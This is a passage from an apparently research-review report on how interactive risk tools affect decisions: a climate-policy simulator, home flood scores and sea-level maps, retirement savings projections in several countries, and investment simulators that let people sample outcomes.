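| Carbon pricing | Rated it more effective | More likely to see it as effective |
| Efficient buildings | Rated them less effective | More likely to see them as effective |
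| New zero-carbon energy | Rated a breakthrough more effective | More likely to see research funding as ineffective |
| Carbon dioxide removal | More likely to choose it as the strongest measure | More likely to see it as ineffective |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The screenshot group had just seen a solution, which may have raised their opinion of the policies in it, and an energy breakthrough is not the same as research funding. But the contrast suggests that people who explore the simulator alone for a few minutes can draw conclusions that a facilitator would have corrected.

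Students who had used En-ROADS were also more confident that tools like it could help them judge climate policy. This was the trial's largest effect, and a student's group accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers. Confidence was highest among those who had explored freely with information about the settings. However, the questions were about tools "such as En-roads", which the screenshot group had never used. The groups gave similar ratings to real proposals from a UN climate agreement and the German government's programme, and felt equally competent to take part in politics.

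The researchers found no significant differences in urgency, emotional concern, beliefs about the effects of climate change, or motivation to act. Workshop participants had reported gains in urgency and motivation. The role-play may explain the contrast, but this comparison doesn't prove it.

### Simulator or role-play?

The Hagen trial cannot establish that, because its participants missed much more than the role-play.

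| | Workshop with role-play | En-ROADS alone | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to change the settings | Yes, often through the facilitator | Yes | No |
| Talk and closing discussion | Yes | No | No |
| Group and assigned roles | Yes | No | No |
| Time | Up to 3 hours | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |

The only randomised comparison is between the last two columns, which differ mainly in whether people could change the settings. The screenshots were an active control because they showed the simulator's results and even a solution, so the trial measures the effect of interactivity, not the effect of En-ROADS compared with nothing. The students answered the questions only once, so if both groups had become more concerned by the same amount, the researchers would have found no difference.

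The trial would probably also have missed effects as large as those in the workshops, even if En-ROADS alone had produced them. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (SD) if all three En-ROADS groups had moved equally, but in the 2018 study urgency rose by 0.38 SD and intentions by 0.28 SD. The students may also have been concerned about climate change already, which would have left little room for their concern to grow.

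Some direct evidence suggests that the social side of the workshops matters, but it comes from participants' own explanations. About a quarter of the leaders interviewed for the 2026 study said that talking with others had influenced what they learned and planned to do. In the 2018 study, people became more hopeful in sessions led by the research team than in those led by self-taught facilitators, but the facilitators were not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

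People can also respond emotionally to an imagined future without taking part in a group. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* describes a game in which British players chose their own path through a story about the future climate. These players felt more empathy, guilt, anxiety and anger than people who played a placebo game. The game did not use En-ROADS, but the result suggests that a story might evoke some of the emotion that the workshop designers expect from the role-play.

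Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to sessions of equal length. One group would do the full workshop, a second would explore En-ROADS with a facilitator but without roles, a third would negotiate without the simulator, and a fourth would attend an ordinary lesson on the same material. If the second group learned as much as the first and took as much action afterwards, organisers could drop the role-play. The same result in the third group would mean they could drop the simulator.

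## Flood scores and sea-level maps for individual homes

En-ROADS estimates how much the whole planet will warm, but someone choosing a house needs a more local estimate. Several American property sites, including Redfin, have added a flood score for each address to their listings. When Redfin tested the score on 17.5 million users, those who had been looking at risky homes went on to choose safer ones. But when other researchers showed coastal residents how rising seas would flood the area around their homes, the residents became less worried.

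### How a flood score is produced

The scores come from First Street, which was a non-profit foundation when Redfin ran its experiment. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. First Street's computer model estimates how often water from heavy rain, rivers, tides and storm surges will reach a property, and how deep it will be. For a river without a gauge, the model uses data from similar rivers that have one. It then allows for 30 years of climate change and combines the likelihood and severity of flooding into a score from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme).

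A small annual flood risk adds up over 30 years, the length of a common American mortgage. A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of staying dry for 30 years, and therefore a 26% chance of flooding at least once.

First Street's model puts about 1.7 times as many properties at a 1% annual risk of flooding as the official maps from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) do. FEMA's maps do not cover the whole country and leave out flooding caused directly by rain. First Street shows users its scores without any margin of error.

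### The Redfin experiment

From October 2020 to early January 2021, Redfin randomly assigned users to see its listings with or without a flood section. The section appeared about two-thirds of the way down the page and showed the score. Users who clicked it could also see the chance of a flood over periods from one to 30 years. Users could not filter their searches by score, and Redfin did not tell sellers about the experiment.

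The flood score describes a house, so it is not personalised in the way a heart-risk score is. It has no sliders, but users can see other scores by opening other listings.

Fairweather and colleagues based most of their analysis on 1.3 million registered users, whom Redfin could recognise on any device. On average, the score did not change which homes they viewed. Most American homes have a low flood risk, so most users had little to react to. The score did affect people who had been viewing high-risk homes before the experiment.

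| Users who had been viewing high-risk homes | Difference from similar users who saw no score |
|---|---|
| Flood score of homes viewed, whole period | −4.7% |
| Flood score of homes viewed, ninth week | −11.8% |
| Chance of making an offer | No detectable difference |
| Flood score of homes they made offers on | −57% |
| Flood score of homes they bought | −59% |
| Days until their first offer | −7% |

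A 57% reduction would lower a flood score of 7 to about 3. People may keep looking at risky homes because browsing is free, and take the score seriously only when they are about to spend their savings. But far fewer people make offers than browse, and the estimate for offers has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Regression to the mean does not explain these differences, because the comparison group had been viewing equally risky homes.

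These users did not start viewing smaller or more expensive homes, but they did start viewing homes in areas less convenient for cycling. The effect on searches was strongest among people interested in homes beside inland rivers and lakes, where FEMA's maps often show no special risk. Fairweather and colleagues conclude that the score worked mainly by giving people new information. Users responded similarly in areas that voted for Biden and areas that voted for Trump.

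The researchers did not ask users what they believed, so the experiment cannot show whether users' beliefs about flood risk became more accurate. A buyer could have avoided a home with a high score because they feared a flood, expensive insurance or what the neighbours would think.

The analysis also warrants caution. Two of the four authors were working for Redfin when the paper came out, one as an employee and the other on contract. Another author publicly registered the trial under the paper's title, *Expecting Climate Change*, more than three years after the trial ended (Metcalfe, 2024). Readers therefore cannot use the registration to confirm that the researchers chose their subgroups before seeing the data, although the researchers did correct their main subgroup results for the number of tests.

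### The effect on prices

The share of a home's viewers who could see its score also varied by chance, so the researchers could estimate the effect on prices. Among high-risk homes away from the waterfront, each extra percentage point of Redfin viewers who could see the score lowered the sale price by $68 relative to the asking price. At that rate, showing the score to every Redfin viewer would lower the price by about $6,800, or 1.7%. The researchers found no significant effect across all listings, or for homes on the waterfront or in FEMA's risk zones, where buyers may have already expected floods.

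Fairweather and colleagues also estimate that high-risk homes would lose about $85,000, or 21% of their value, if every buyer in the country saw the scores. This figure is probably too high even on their own assumptions. They divide $6,800 by 8%, because 40% of Redfin users took part and Redfin had 20% of the market. But the $6,800 already refers to all Redfin viewers, including those outside the experiment, so the right divisor appears to be 20%, which gives $34,000. Both figures assume that the effect grows in proportion to the share of buyers who see the scores, far beyond anything the researchers observed.

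### Maps that made residents less concerned

Governments and campaigners have published maps of future coastal flooding in the hope that people will worry more about a threat to their own neighbourhood than about a global one. Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel (2019) tested this with 2,201 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, randomly showing some of them a map of projected flooding in their own zip code. The 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*, a summary from Mildenberger's research group, reports that the map made people less concerned about sea-level rise, mainly those who accepted climate science. The drop was smaller where the map showed extreme flooding, but many people in areas with some projected flooding also became less concerned.

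Some of them may have learned that their own home was safe. Suppose Maria lives ten streets from the bay and vaguely fears that the sea will reach her house. The map shows the flooding stopping four streets from the shore, so she reasonably worries less about her house. An accurate cancer calculator similarly reassures people who overestimate their risk.

But a second experiment found that people also became less concerned when the map showed their own home under water. Mildenberger, Sahn and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of using maps to communicate sea-level rise*, surveyed 1,243 people living near the edge of a projected flood zone in four coastal areas of the United States. This time, each map marked the person's own house. *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, a summary of the results by Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues, reports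 that the harm people expected to suffer personally fell by 0.58 standard deviations among those just outside the zone and by 0.37 among those inside it.

The researchers think an overhead map may focus attention on private property and away from damage to roads, services and the local economy. To test a different message, they told some Bay Area residents how much rising seas would lengthen local commutes. These residents expected 0.22 standard deviations more harm than those who were not told. The maps and the commute information both concerned the year 2100, so the distant date alone cannot explain why the maps lowered concern.

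The date may still have mattered for the maps. The survey asked about harm to the residents themselves, and few adults expect to be living in the same house in 2100. Someone who had feared a flood within ten years could reasonably feel relieved to see one projected for the end of the century.

### What buyers and residents can do

A buyer who sees a flood score of 9 can open another listing in a few seconds and gets the full benefit of choosing a safer house. Residents who see their own home under water on a sea-level map have no such easy response. Moving is expensive, a sea wall requires the agreement of neighbours and taxpayers, and cutting emissions requires the cooperation of whole countries. One person's support for a climate policy has almost no effect on whether their house floods.

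Owners also have more reason than buyers to reject bad news. In a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder (2024), cited by Fairweather and colleagues, homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk did not change their beliefs when shown First Street's estimate. The prediabetes users also responded weakly to bad news. Palm and Bolsen likewise report in *"Sea-level rise won't affect my house"* that flood maps did not sway coastal residents in Florida.

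The Redfin and map results are less contradictory than they look, because Redfin recorded what people did and the map studies asked people how they felt. Redfin users may also have become less worried on average, since most were looking at homes with low scores.

Lower concern did not make residents less willing to support public measures. In the first map study, people who saw a map were as willing to pay for adaptation as those who did not. In the second, residents inside the flood zone became more supportive of expanding flood insurance, although they expected less harm to themselves. But the maps did not increase people's intentions to contribute individually.

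*Rising seas, rising concerns* (2026) also suggests that support for policy depends on more than a threat to one's own property. Coastal residents affected by rising seas were more likely to support policies to limit climate change, but the link was strongest among people with close ties to their community, not those with the most money at stake. The study did not assign exposure at random, so people who live by the sea may differ in other ways.

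Local information can prompt people to take private action when it is easy. The Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen* and Nautilus' *How to really convince people to prepare for climate disasters* describe how Nurit Nobel and Michael Hiscox emailed nearly 13,000 Australian homeowners tips on protecting their homes from wildfires. Homeowners whose email named their suburb were nearly twice as likely to click through as those whose email did not. However, a click does not show that a homeowner followed the tips, and the emails named a place without estimating anyone's risk.

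### Disputes over the scores

No seller or agent complained to Redfin during its experiment, probably because none of them knew about it. Redfin then showed the scores to all its users, and other sites adopted them. Zillow, the largest American property site, added them in 2024 and removed them in November 2025. Inman's *Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings* (2025) reports that agents had complained of lost sales and that a California listing service had questioned the data's accuracy. The removal affected more than a million listings, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*. Zillow now links to First Street's website instead.

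Art Carter, who runs the listing service, said that showing a home's chance of flooding could affect its "perceived desirability", according to *Zillow drops climate risk scores after agents complained of lost sales*. The Redfin experiment suggests he was right about this. He also doubted that areas that hadn't flooded in the past 40 or 50 years were likely to flood in the next five.

That argument is stronger when the estimated risk is higher. A home with a 1% annual risk has about a 60% chance of staying dry for 50 years, so 50 dry years are weak evidence against the estimate. With a 10% annual risk, the chance is only about 0.5%, and that record would suggest that the estimate was too high, at least for the past climate.

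Real Estate News (2025) reports that Carter's organisation has asked other sites to remove flood maps and predicted probabilities but does not object to plain scores. The probabilities are the easiest part of the forecast to check, because researchers can compare a 1% annual risk with how many such homes flood. A score of 7 out of 10 does not predict any particular number of floods.

Two states have since sued First Street, Nebraska in August 2026 and Florida in October. In *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc*, the Nebraska Attorney General alleges that the scores are much higher than past insurance claims would suggest and don't account for some of the steps owners take to protect their homes. The complaint quotes First Street's policy of not changing scores in response to individual disputes. Nebraska accepts that any such model will contain errors, but objects to First Street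 presenting its predictions as facts without explaining their limits.

One reason to doubt flood scores for individual homes is that models disagree. Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026) reports that Bloomberg News compared First Street's flood estimates for Los Angeles with those of an academic team and found that they overlapped only a quarter of the time. At least one model must therefore be wrong about many homes, but the comparison doesn't show which. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg that scientific models can disagree without anyone intending to deceive. She has concerns about First Street's marketing, but also fears that lawsuits like Florida's could discourage companies from publishing climate risk data.

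The Redfin experiment cannot show whether the flood scores were accurate, because buyers might have avoided a home just as readily if its high score had been wrong. The seller would then have lost money because of an estimate they had not asked for and could not correct. A wrong result from a heart calculator mostly affects the person who receives it, so nobody else has much reason to challenge it.

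It is also unclear how much the scores still influence buyers. *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026), a Realtor.com press release, reports that shoppers in some expensive areas still consider high-risk homes over safer ones nearby. *Buyers Aren't Necessarily Avoiding High Climate Risk Homes* (Meenan, 2026) points to affordability as a reason. Yet counties with a high flood risk had a net loss of about 63,000 residents in 2025, nearly double the previous year's, according to a Redfin analysis described in *Flood-prone counties lost residents at double previous rate* (Healey, 2026). Neither analysis compares people who saw the scores with similar people who did not, and residents may have left because of insurance costs or house prices.

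## Retirement calculators

Many employees can save more for retirement by changing one number on a payroll form. Payroll and pension records show whether they did, so researchers can measure a retirement calculator's effect on behaviour without asking people about their intentions. In the main trials, the average effect on saving has ranged from undetectable to a few dollars a week.

### The saver's calculation

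An employee deciding how much to save has to choose a target retirement income, subtract any pension they expect from the state or their employer, and find the contribution that would produce the rest. That last step takes two calculations, one to turn decades of contributions into a pot of money and another to turn the pot into a yearly income. Both involve compound growth, in which savings earn returns on earlier returns as well as on the original sum.

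Researchers test people's grasp of compound growth by asking, for example, how much $100 will be worth after 20 periods if it grows by 10% in each period. The right answer is $100 × 1.1²⁰, or about $673, because the increases get larger. The second is 10% of $110, or $11, and the twentieth is about $61. Someone who instead adds $10 twenty times will answer $300.

The same mistake affects the second calculation. If the saver spends the $673 in equal amounts over the next 20 periods, the unspent part keeps growing, so the saver can spend $79 a period. Someone who expects $300 and divides it by 20 will predict $15.

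The mistake is easy to make because it hardly matters at first. After two periods, ignoring compounding makes the answer wrong by only $1. People also retire only once, so they have little chance to learn from experience. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2023) asked American federal employees three such questions in *Are Retirement Planning Tools Substitutes or Complements to Financial Capability?* On each question, only about 30% came within 10% of the right answer. They also gave each person a score, where 0 means ignoring compounding completely and 1 means allowing for it correctly. The average was 0.48, which corresponds to an answer of about $360 to the question above.

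Correcting this mistake does not necessarily make people save more. Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2012) show in *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?* that it has two opposing effects. A saver who learns that each dollar will grow more than they thought has a stronger reason to save, but can also reach the same goal by saving less. Someone who wanted $673 and expected their money only to triple would have set aside $224, when $100 was enough. A calculator could therefore improve a saver's decision while lowering their contributions, which would look like a failure in a trial that measured only contributions.

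### A calculator for federal employees

Goda, Levy and their co-authors tested an online calculator at the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. Its employees can pay into a retirement account called the Thrift Savings Plan, and the agency adds money when they do. In December 2017 the agency emailed all 5,426 employees a link to one of two versions of the calculator, chosen at random.

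The inputs to both versions were the employee's salary, expected retirement age, current savings and desired standard of living in retirement. The versions treated the savings differently.

| | Treatment tool | Active control |
|---|---|---|
| Income goal for retirement | Yes | Yes |
| Projected income from pension and Social Security | Yes | Yes |
| Projected income from the savings account | Yes | No, users had to estimate it themselves |
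| Slider to try other contributions and close the gap to the goal | Yes | No |
| Link and phone number for changing contributions | Yes | Yes |

Forty-eight percent of the employees clicked the link, which the researchers counted as using the tool. Among these users, the treatment tool raised contributions by $174 a year relative to the active control. This is 2.3% of average contributions according to the paper's abstract, but 2.5% according to its main text.

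Comparing only users probably did not reintroduce self-selection here, as it normally would, because both groups received the same emails and clicked before they could see any difference between the tools. The comparison needed an active control, because a group offered no tool would have had no users.

Across everyone invited, including those who never clicked, the difference was $61 a year and not statistically significant. This is consistent with the result for users, because an effect of $174 on 48% of employees would average about $84 across all of them, which is hard to detect when contributions vary by thousands of dollars.

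The $174 increase is an annual rate, but the payroll records end in April 2018, less than five months after the first email. Goda and colleagues think the increase may last because people seldom change their contributions. The trial also cannot show whether the slider mattered, because everyone who got the slider also got the projection from savings.

### Who used the tool and who responded to it

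The employees who most needed to save more were the least likely to open the calculator. Users had been contributing at an average rate of $7,270 a year, compared with $5,382 for non-users. Among the 1,435 employees who had answered a survey before the trial, each additional $5,700 or so in yearly contributions was associated with 32% higher odds of using the calculator.

The calculator also had a larger effect on users who knew more about finance, which the survey measured with five questions on subjects such as inflation, mortgages and bond prices.

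| Users who answered the survey | Estimated effect on yearly contributions |
|---|---|
| Financial knowledge one SD below average | −$195 |
| Average financial knowledge | +$133 |
| Financial knowledge one SD above average | +$461 |
| No bachelor's degree | −$211 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +$285 |

The negative figures are too uncertain to show that the tool made anyone save less, but there is no sign that it led less knowledgeable users to save more. The difference by financial knowledge is more reliable than the difference by education, which was only marginally significant.

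The researchers found no evidence that people who made the largest errors about compound growth gained the most from the projection. They had expected this because they designed the projection to do the compounding for people who could not do it themselves. The result casts doubt on whether the tool worked by correcting those errors. They also found no evidence that the tool had a different effect on people who strongly prefer money now to money later.

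Users may need some financial knowledge to benefit from a projection, much as people with high numeracy learned the most from a cancer calculator. Users of the retirement calculator had to enter their own balance and contributions and understand the plan's terms. Goda and colleagues suggest that future tools fill in these details from the employer's records and that some employees may need individual advice, but neither idea was part of the trial.

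### Projections sent by post

In an earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota, researchers sent projections through internal mail, so employees didn't have to click to see them. The experiment covered 16,881 employees, most of whom already had a compulsory retirement plan. About a quarter also made voluntary contributions. The researchers randomly assigned whole departments to receive either nothing or one of three brochures (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2013, a later version of the paper).

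| Brochure | Extra share who changed their contributions | Extra contributions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planning guide | +0.8 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Guide and projected pot | +1.4 | No significant difference |
| Guide, projected pot and projected income | +1.2 | +$85 |

These figures are relative to employees who received nothing, about 4% of whom changed their contributions. "Changed" includes starting, stopping, raising and lowering them. The $85 is an average over everyone sent the full brochure, including the roughly 95% who changed nothing. Those who did make changes raised their contributions by about $1,150 a year more than those who made changes in the comparison group. That larger figure is a less reliable measure of the brochure's effect, because the brochure may have affected who made a change.

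It is also unclear how much the projections added to the guide. People who received all three parts did not save significantly more than those who received the guide alone, so the $85 is the effect of the whole package compared with being sent nothing. The package included practical help, such as a form that existing contributors could use to change their payments.

The projections were only weakly personalised. The researchers did not have employees' account balances, so they could not show employees whether their savings were on track. They used each employee's age to show how much example contributions, such as an extra $100 every two weeks, would add to that person's retirement income.

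About 22% of employees answered a later survey. Respondents who were sent the full brochure were five percentage points more likely to have tried to work out how much to save. They also felt better informed and more certain about their future income. They were no more likely to agree that they understood how saving now affects income later, but most people had already agreed strongly, so there was little room for improvement.

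The effect was smaller among people who put off thinking about retirement. It was $233 a year smaller for a person one standard deviation above average on a measure of this tendency. People who struggled to pay their bills also responded less, which may have been sensible.

In Minnesota, however, financial knowledge made no detectable difference. Goda and colleagues suggest that the university's employees were too similar in education and financial skill for a difference to appear. Another possible reason is that a brochure is easier to use than a calculator that requires account details. The federal result therefore does not establish that projections always help knowledgeable people most.

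### Two years of projections in Australia

The Minnesota researchers followed employees for about six months. In *Motivated saving*, Smyrnis, Bateman and colleagues followed members of Cbus for two years. Cbus is an Australian pension fund that mainly serves the building industry. Employers had to pay 9.5% of each member's earnings into the fund, and members could add more.

Cbus mailed projections to some members in late 2013 and again in 2014. Each showed the member's likely savings at age 67 and the yearly income they would provide for 25 years. The projections used each member's own balance and recent contributions, so they were more personalised than those in Minnesota, but they were not interactive.

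| | No projection | Projection in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Made a voluntary contribution, first year | 11.5% | 12.9% |
| Made a voluntary contribution, second year | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average voluntary contribution, first year | A$287 | A$419 |
| Average voluntary contribution, second year | A$391 | A$524 |
| Contacted the fund, first year | 22.9% | 35.9% |
| Contacted the fund, second year | 26.8% | 27.9% |

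The extra saving was almost the same in both years, at A$132 and A$133. However, members received a new projection early in the second year, so the trial shows that repeated projections kept working, but not whether a single one would have a lasting effect. The second-year difference in the share of members who contributed was small enough to be due to chance. Smyrnis and colleagues estimate that the average increase would add about A$8,000 to a member's retirement savings if it continued for 30 years.

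In 2013 Cbus randomly chose which members would receive a projection, but did not set up a comparison group. In 2014 it sent projections to almost all eligible members and randomly chose about 20,000 to go without. The researchers then matched members from the two groups on age, sex, account balance and years in the fund. This was not a standard randomised trial, but because chance played a part in forming both groups, the comparison is probably better than most that rely on matching.

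The letters may also have worked as reminders, since they invited members to ask for more information and review their contributions, while the comparison group received only the usual annual statement. Members called, emailed and wrote to the fund much more in the first year, which could be because the letters reminded them to or because the projections told them something new.

In a separate online experiment, Smyrnis and colleagues asked 1,615 Australians to make ten imaginary decisions about saving from their spare income. On average, 62.5% chose to save something extra in each decision. Official statistics suggest that only about 24% of Australian pension fund members make extra contributions of their own.

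### Small and null results in Chile and South Africa

In *Personalized Information as a Tool to Improve Pension Savings*, Fuentes, Lafortune and colleagues (2023) tested whether a personal projection works better than general advice. They placed self-service kiosks in government offices in and around Santiago, Chile. The trial included 2,547 people, according to J-PAL's *Personalizing Information to Improve Retirement Savings in Chile*.

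All participants learned that they could raise their pension by contributing every month, adding voluntary savings, or retiring later. A randomly chosen comparison group saw how much each step would raise a typical pension, in percentages. The others saw their own projected pension and how much each step would add to it, in pesos. One woman, who had contributed in five of the previous 12 months, could expect a pension of about $250 a month. Contributing every month would more than double that, while working an extra year would add a little under 10%.

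Users who saw their own projection could also go back and try other settings, but few did, so the trial tested personalisation much more than interactivity.

Over the next eight months, the personal projection raised voluntary saving by about 10%. Few people made voluntary contributions, and the increase came from an extra 0.5 to 1 in every 100 people making them. Total saving, which includes compulsory contributions, did not rise significantly. Goda, Levy and their co-authors cite the Chilean trial as a case of a calculator having a negligible effect, which is fair for total saving but not for voluntary saving.

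The average combines two opposite responses. Before receiving any information, each person said in a short survey at the kiosk what pension they expected. After seeing the projection, people who had expected too much increased their voluntary saving, while those who had expected too little reduced their compulsory contributions, which in Chile usually means doing less formal work or declaring less pay. Fuentes and colleagues argue that a simple reminder about pensions would have affected both groups in the same way, so the difference suggests that people were responding to the projected amount.

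The savers in Chile who received bad news therefore acted on it, unlike many of the prediabetes users who had underestimated their risk. But savers who had overestimated their pensions also became more likely to retire, even though the obvious response to a small pension is to keep working. The researchers suggest that some, especially the unemployed, decided that their pension was unlikely to improve.

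In *On track for retirement?*, Olckers (2021) tested a calculator that showed employees of a large company in South Africa their projected retirement income. More than 60% of them contributed 7.5% of their pay, the lowest rate the company allowed, although financial advisers recommend 15%. The calculator had a negligible effect on contributions.

Olckers suggests that many of these employees would prefer to save less than the minimum. If so, a calculator could change their minds without changing their contributions. An employee who wanted to save 4% and now wants to save 7% would still pay 7.5%. The minimum would also hide the opposite response, because an employee who learned that they were saving more than they needed could not cut back.

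### Why the results differ

The federal calculator's $174 effect covers only people who opened it, while the Minnesota brochure's $85 effect covers everyone who was sent it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The table uses results for everyone assigned in each trial. It leaves out South Africa, where the effect was negligible.

| | Comparison group received | To see the projection, people had to | Average effect |
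|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees | A similar calculator without the projection from savings | Click a link and enter their details | $61 a year, not significant |
| Minnesota | Nothing | Open a brochure | $85 a year |
| Australia, first year | The usual statement | Open a letter | A$132 a year |
| Chile | General advice at the same kiosk | Visit a kiosk and scan their ID | 10% more voluntary saving, no significant change in total saving |

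The clearest increases came from the two trials that compared projections with ordinary mail or no mail. That would make sense if part of the benefit comes from a reminder to think about retirement, because the comparison groups in the federal and Chilean trials were reminded too. The federal trial measured only what the projection and slider added to a tool that already set a goal and linked to the savings plan, so its smaller figure does not mean that a brochure works better than a calculator.

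How a projection is delivered affects who sees it as well as how many people do. Chile's pension regulator already had an online simulator, but its users tended to be well-paid people who saved a lot, and only 30% were women. Kiosk users had wages and savings much like those of pension members in general, and 52% were women. In the first two months, many people gave up at the ID card and fingerprint scanners, so the researchers hired students to help. More than 93% of participants completed the process with an assistant.

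A projection can also fail to change how much people save because acting on it is difficult. Federal employees could follow a link to the savings plan, and existing contributors in Minnesota were given a form. In Australia, members who wanted the main tax advantage usually had to arrange it through their employer's payroll office. Chileans could save more through a separate voluntary account, but even in 2021 only 22% of pension members had one.

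None of the trials varied only how difficult it was to act, so this explanation remains a guess. The trial of the Minnesota planning guide came closest, and the guide had at most a small effect. The Australian online experiment weakly suggests that small obstacles matter. In an average round, 48% of people saved nothing when they first had to say whether they wanted to save, compared with 28% when they went straight to a list of amounts that included zero. The two versions used different participants, ran four months apart and involved no real money.

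The trials also differed in country, income, pension rules and what people believed beforehand. There are five trials and at least as many differences between them, so we can't be confident in any single explanation of the results.

### The assumptions behind a projection

Every projection depends on an assumed rate of return, and small changes in that rate make a large difference over a working life. Over 30 years, $100 grows to $432 at 5% a year and to $1,006 at 8%. A designer who sets a high default rate could make users feel richer and save less.

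The federal trial tested the effect of the default return by randomly setting it to 5% or 8% in the treatment tool, though users could change it. The tool raised contributions by an estimated $249 a year with the 5% default and $101 with the 8% default. This difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from roughly $360 less saving at the higher default to $65 more, so the trial does not rule out that a higher default reduces saving.

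In Minnesota, the researchers randomly varied the assumed return between 3%, 5% and 7% and again found no effect on saving. Two other assumptions did affect it, including the example amounts for the extra contribution in each pay period. Some brochures used $50, $100 and $250, while others used $100, $200 and $500. The larger examples raised contributions by $104 a year, more than the full brochure's average effect compared with no post. People who had seen particular amounts were no more likely to contribute exactly those amounts, so they were not simply copying the examples.

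Employees also saved more if their brochure assumed retirement at 67 instead of 65. People who plan to retire later normally need to save less, because they have more time to save and fewer years of retirement to pay for. The brochure did not change the age at which employees expected to retire. Goda and colleagues conclude that employees were probably responding to the larger projected sums.

The brochures rounded yearly incomes to the nearest $100 to avoid false precision, but rounding does not show how much actual income could differ from the projection. Chile's online simulator gives a range of possible pensions. The simplified version at the kiosks showed only the average, so its users could not tell how likely they were to receive much less.

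## Investment simulators that let people sample outcomes

A retirement projection usually gives savers one figure or a range. An investment simulator can instead let them draw possible results one at a time, such as a gain of 12%, a loss of 3%, and a gain of 25%. Psychologists call this simulated experience, because the user sees a series of results without living through them or risking any money.

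In early experiments, people who sampled outcomes in a simulator judged investment risk more accurately and put more money into shares. A much larger replication found neither effect.

### Described and sampled probabilities

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments in which some people read the odds of a gamble and others learn them by clicking a button that draws results at random. One choice is between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (an expected loss of 3.2). Most people take the certain loss after reading the odds but take the gamble after sampling. Across many experiments, when the rare outcome had a probability of 5% or less, choices after sampling differed from choices after reading by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

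This is partly because small samples often miss rare events. Suppose an investment has a 5% chance of a large loss each year, and each user samples ten years.

| Large losses in ten draws | Share of users | Risk suggested by their own draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 0% |
| One | 31.5% | 10% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 20% or more |

The average across all users is correct, but about 60% of them see no large loss. A user would need 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

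Real experience can mislead people in the same way. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations against measles, mumps and rubella to have an even chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in 2 of every 10,000 children.

People who sample outcomes can underweight a rare event because they never see it. But even those who have seen it often choose as if it were less likely than it is, perhaps because they rely on a few recent or memorable draws. By contrast, people who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. Sampling could therefore correct an exaggerated fear of a crash or make people complacent about one.

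### The risk tool

In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) compared four ways of explaining an investment. Participants divided money between a risk-free fund and a risky one. They learned about the funds from a numerical description, sampled returns, a graph, or a "risk tool" that combined these formats.

Users of the risk tool used a slider to choose a split between the funds and then sampled possible returns, which built up into a graph. They took 14.5 samples on average. The tool then showed eight more samples and quickly filled in the rest of the graph, so users could still see rare losses that their own samples had missed.

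Users of the risk tool put a larger share of their money into the risky fund than people who read the description did. They also estimated its expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately.

### Choosing again after 130 draws

*Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) tested whether sampling would change a choice people had already made. The experiment offered 535 students in Zurich five one-year investments. One paid a guaranteed 3.6%, and another followed a share index with no protection against losses. The other three protected 100%, 90% or 80% of the student's money but passed on only part of the index's gains.

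In the main version, students read about the index's past returns and chose an investment. They then drew 30 returns from the index and 20 for each investment, 130 in all, and chose again. The draws came from the same returns they had read about. In two other versions, students sampled before reading the description. The table pools the experiment's seven versions by whether students read or sampled first.

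| Order | Students | Second choice riskier | Second choice safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then sampling | 418 | 36% | 12% |
| Sampling, then description | 117 | 17% | 21% |

The second row makes it unlikely that students took more risk just because they were choosing a second time. It also suggests that reading the description after sampling did not shift students' choices in a consistent direction. However, 38% of this group switched investments, so many students probably had no firm preference.

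To check for regret, the researchers showed students the return on their investment and asked how satisfied they were with their choice. In the first experiment, with 105 students, average satisfaction was 4.23 out of 6 with the choice made before sampling and 4.08 with the one made after, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about regret, because students answered within minutes and had only about 20 Swiss francs at stake.

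The same 105 students estimated the chance of various returns before sampling and again after their first 30 draws.

| One-year result | True chance | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 26% | 10% | 15% |

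Most estimates improved, but the median estimate for the worst losses dropped from nearly right to about half the true figure. The average error on that question still fell, from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, probably because fewer students made extreme guesses. Small samples don't explain the low median, since a typical student would have seen about three such losses in 30 draws. The low median is consistent with people's tendency to give too little weight to rare events they have sampled. This underestimate matters because students were deciding how much protection against large losses to buy.

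### Fourteen decisions over several weeks

Real investors can change their minds after they see how their money is doing. In *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2016) had a broad sample of German adults make 14 decisions, one a day, each covering half a year of a simulated seven-year investment. They randomly assigned 551 people to three groups. The first read a description with a clear bar chart, the second sampled possible values of the investment after seven years, and the third also watched each sampled investment rise and fall over those years.

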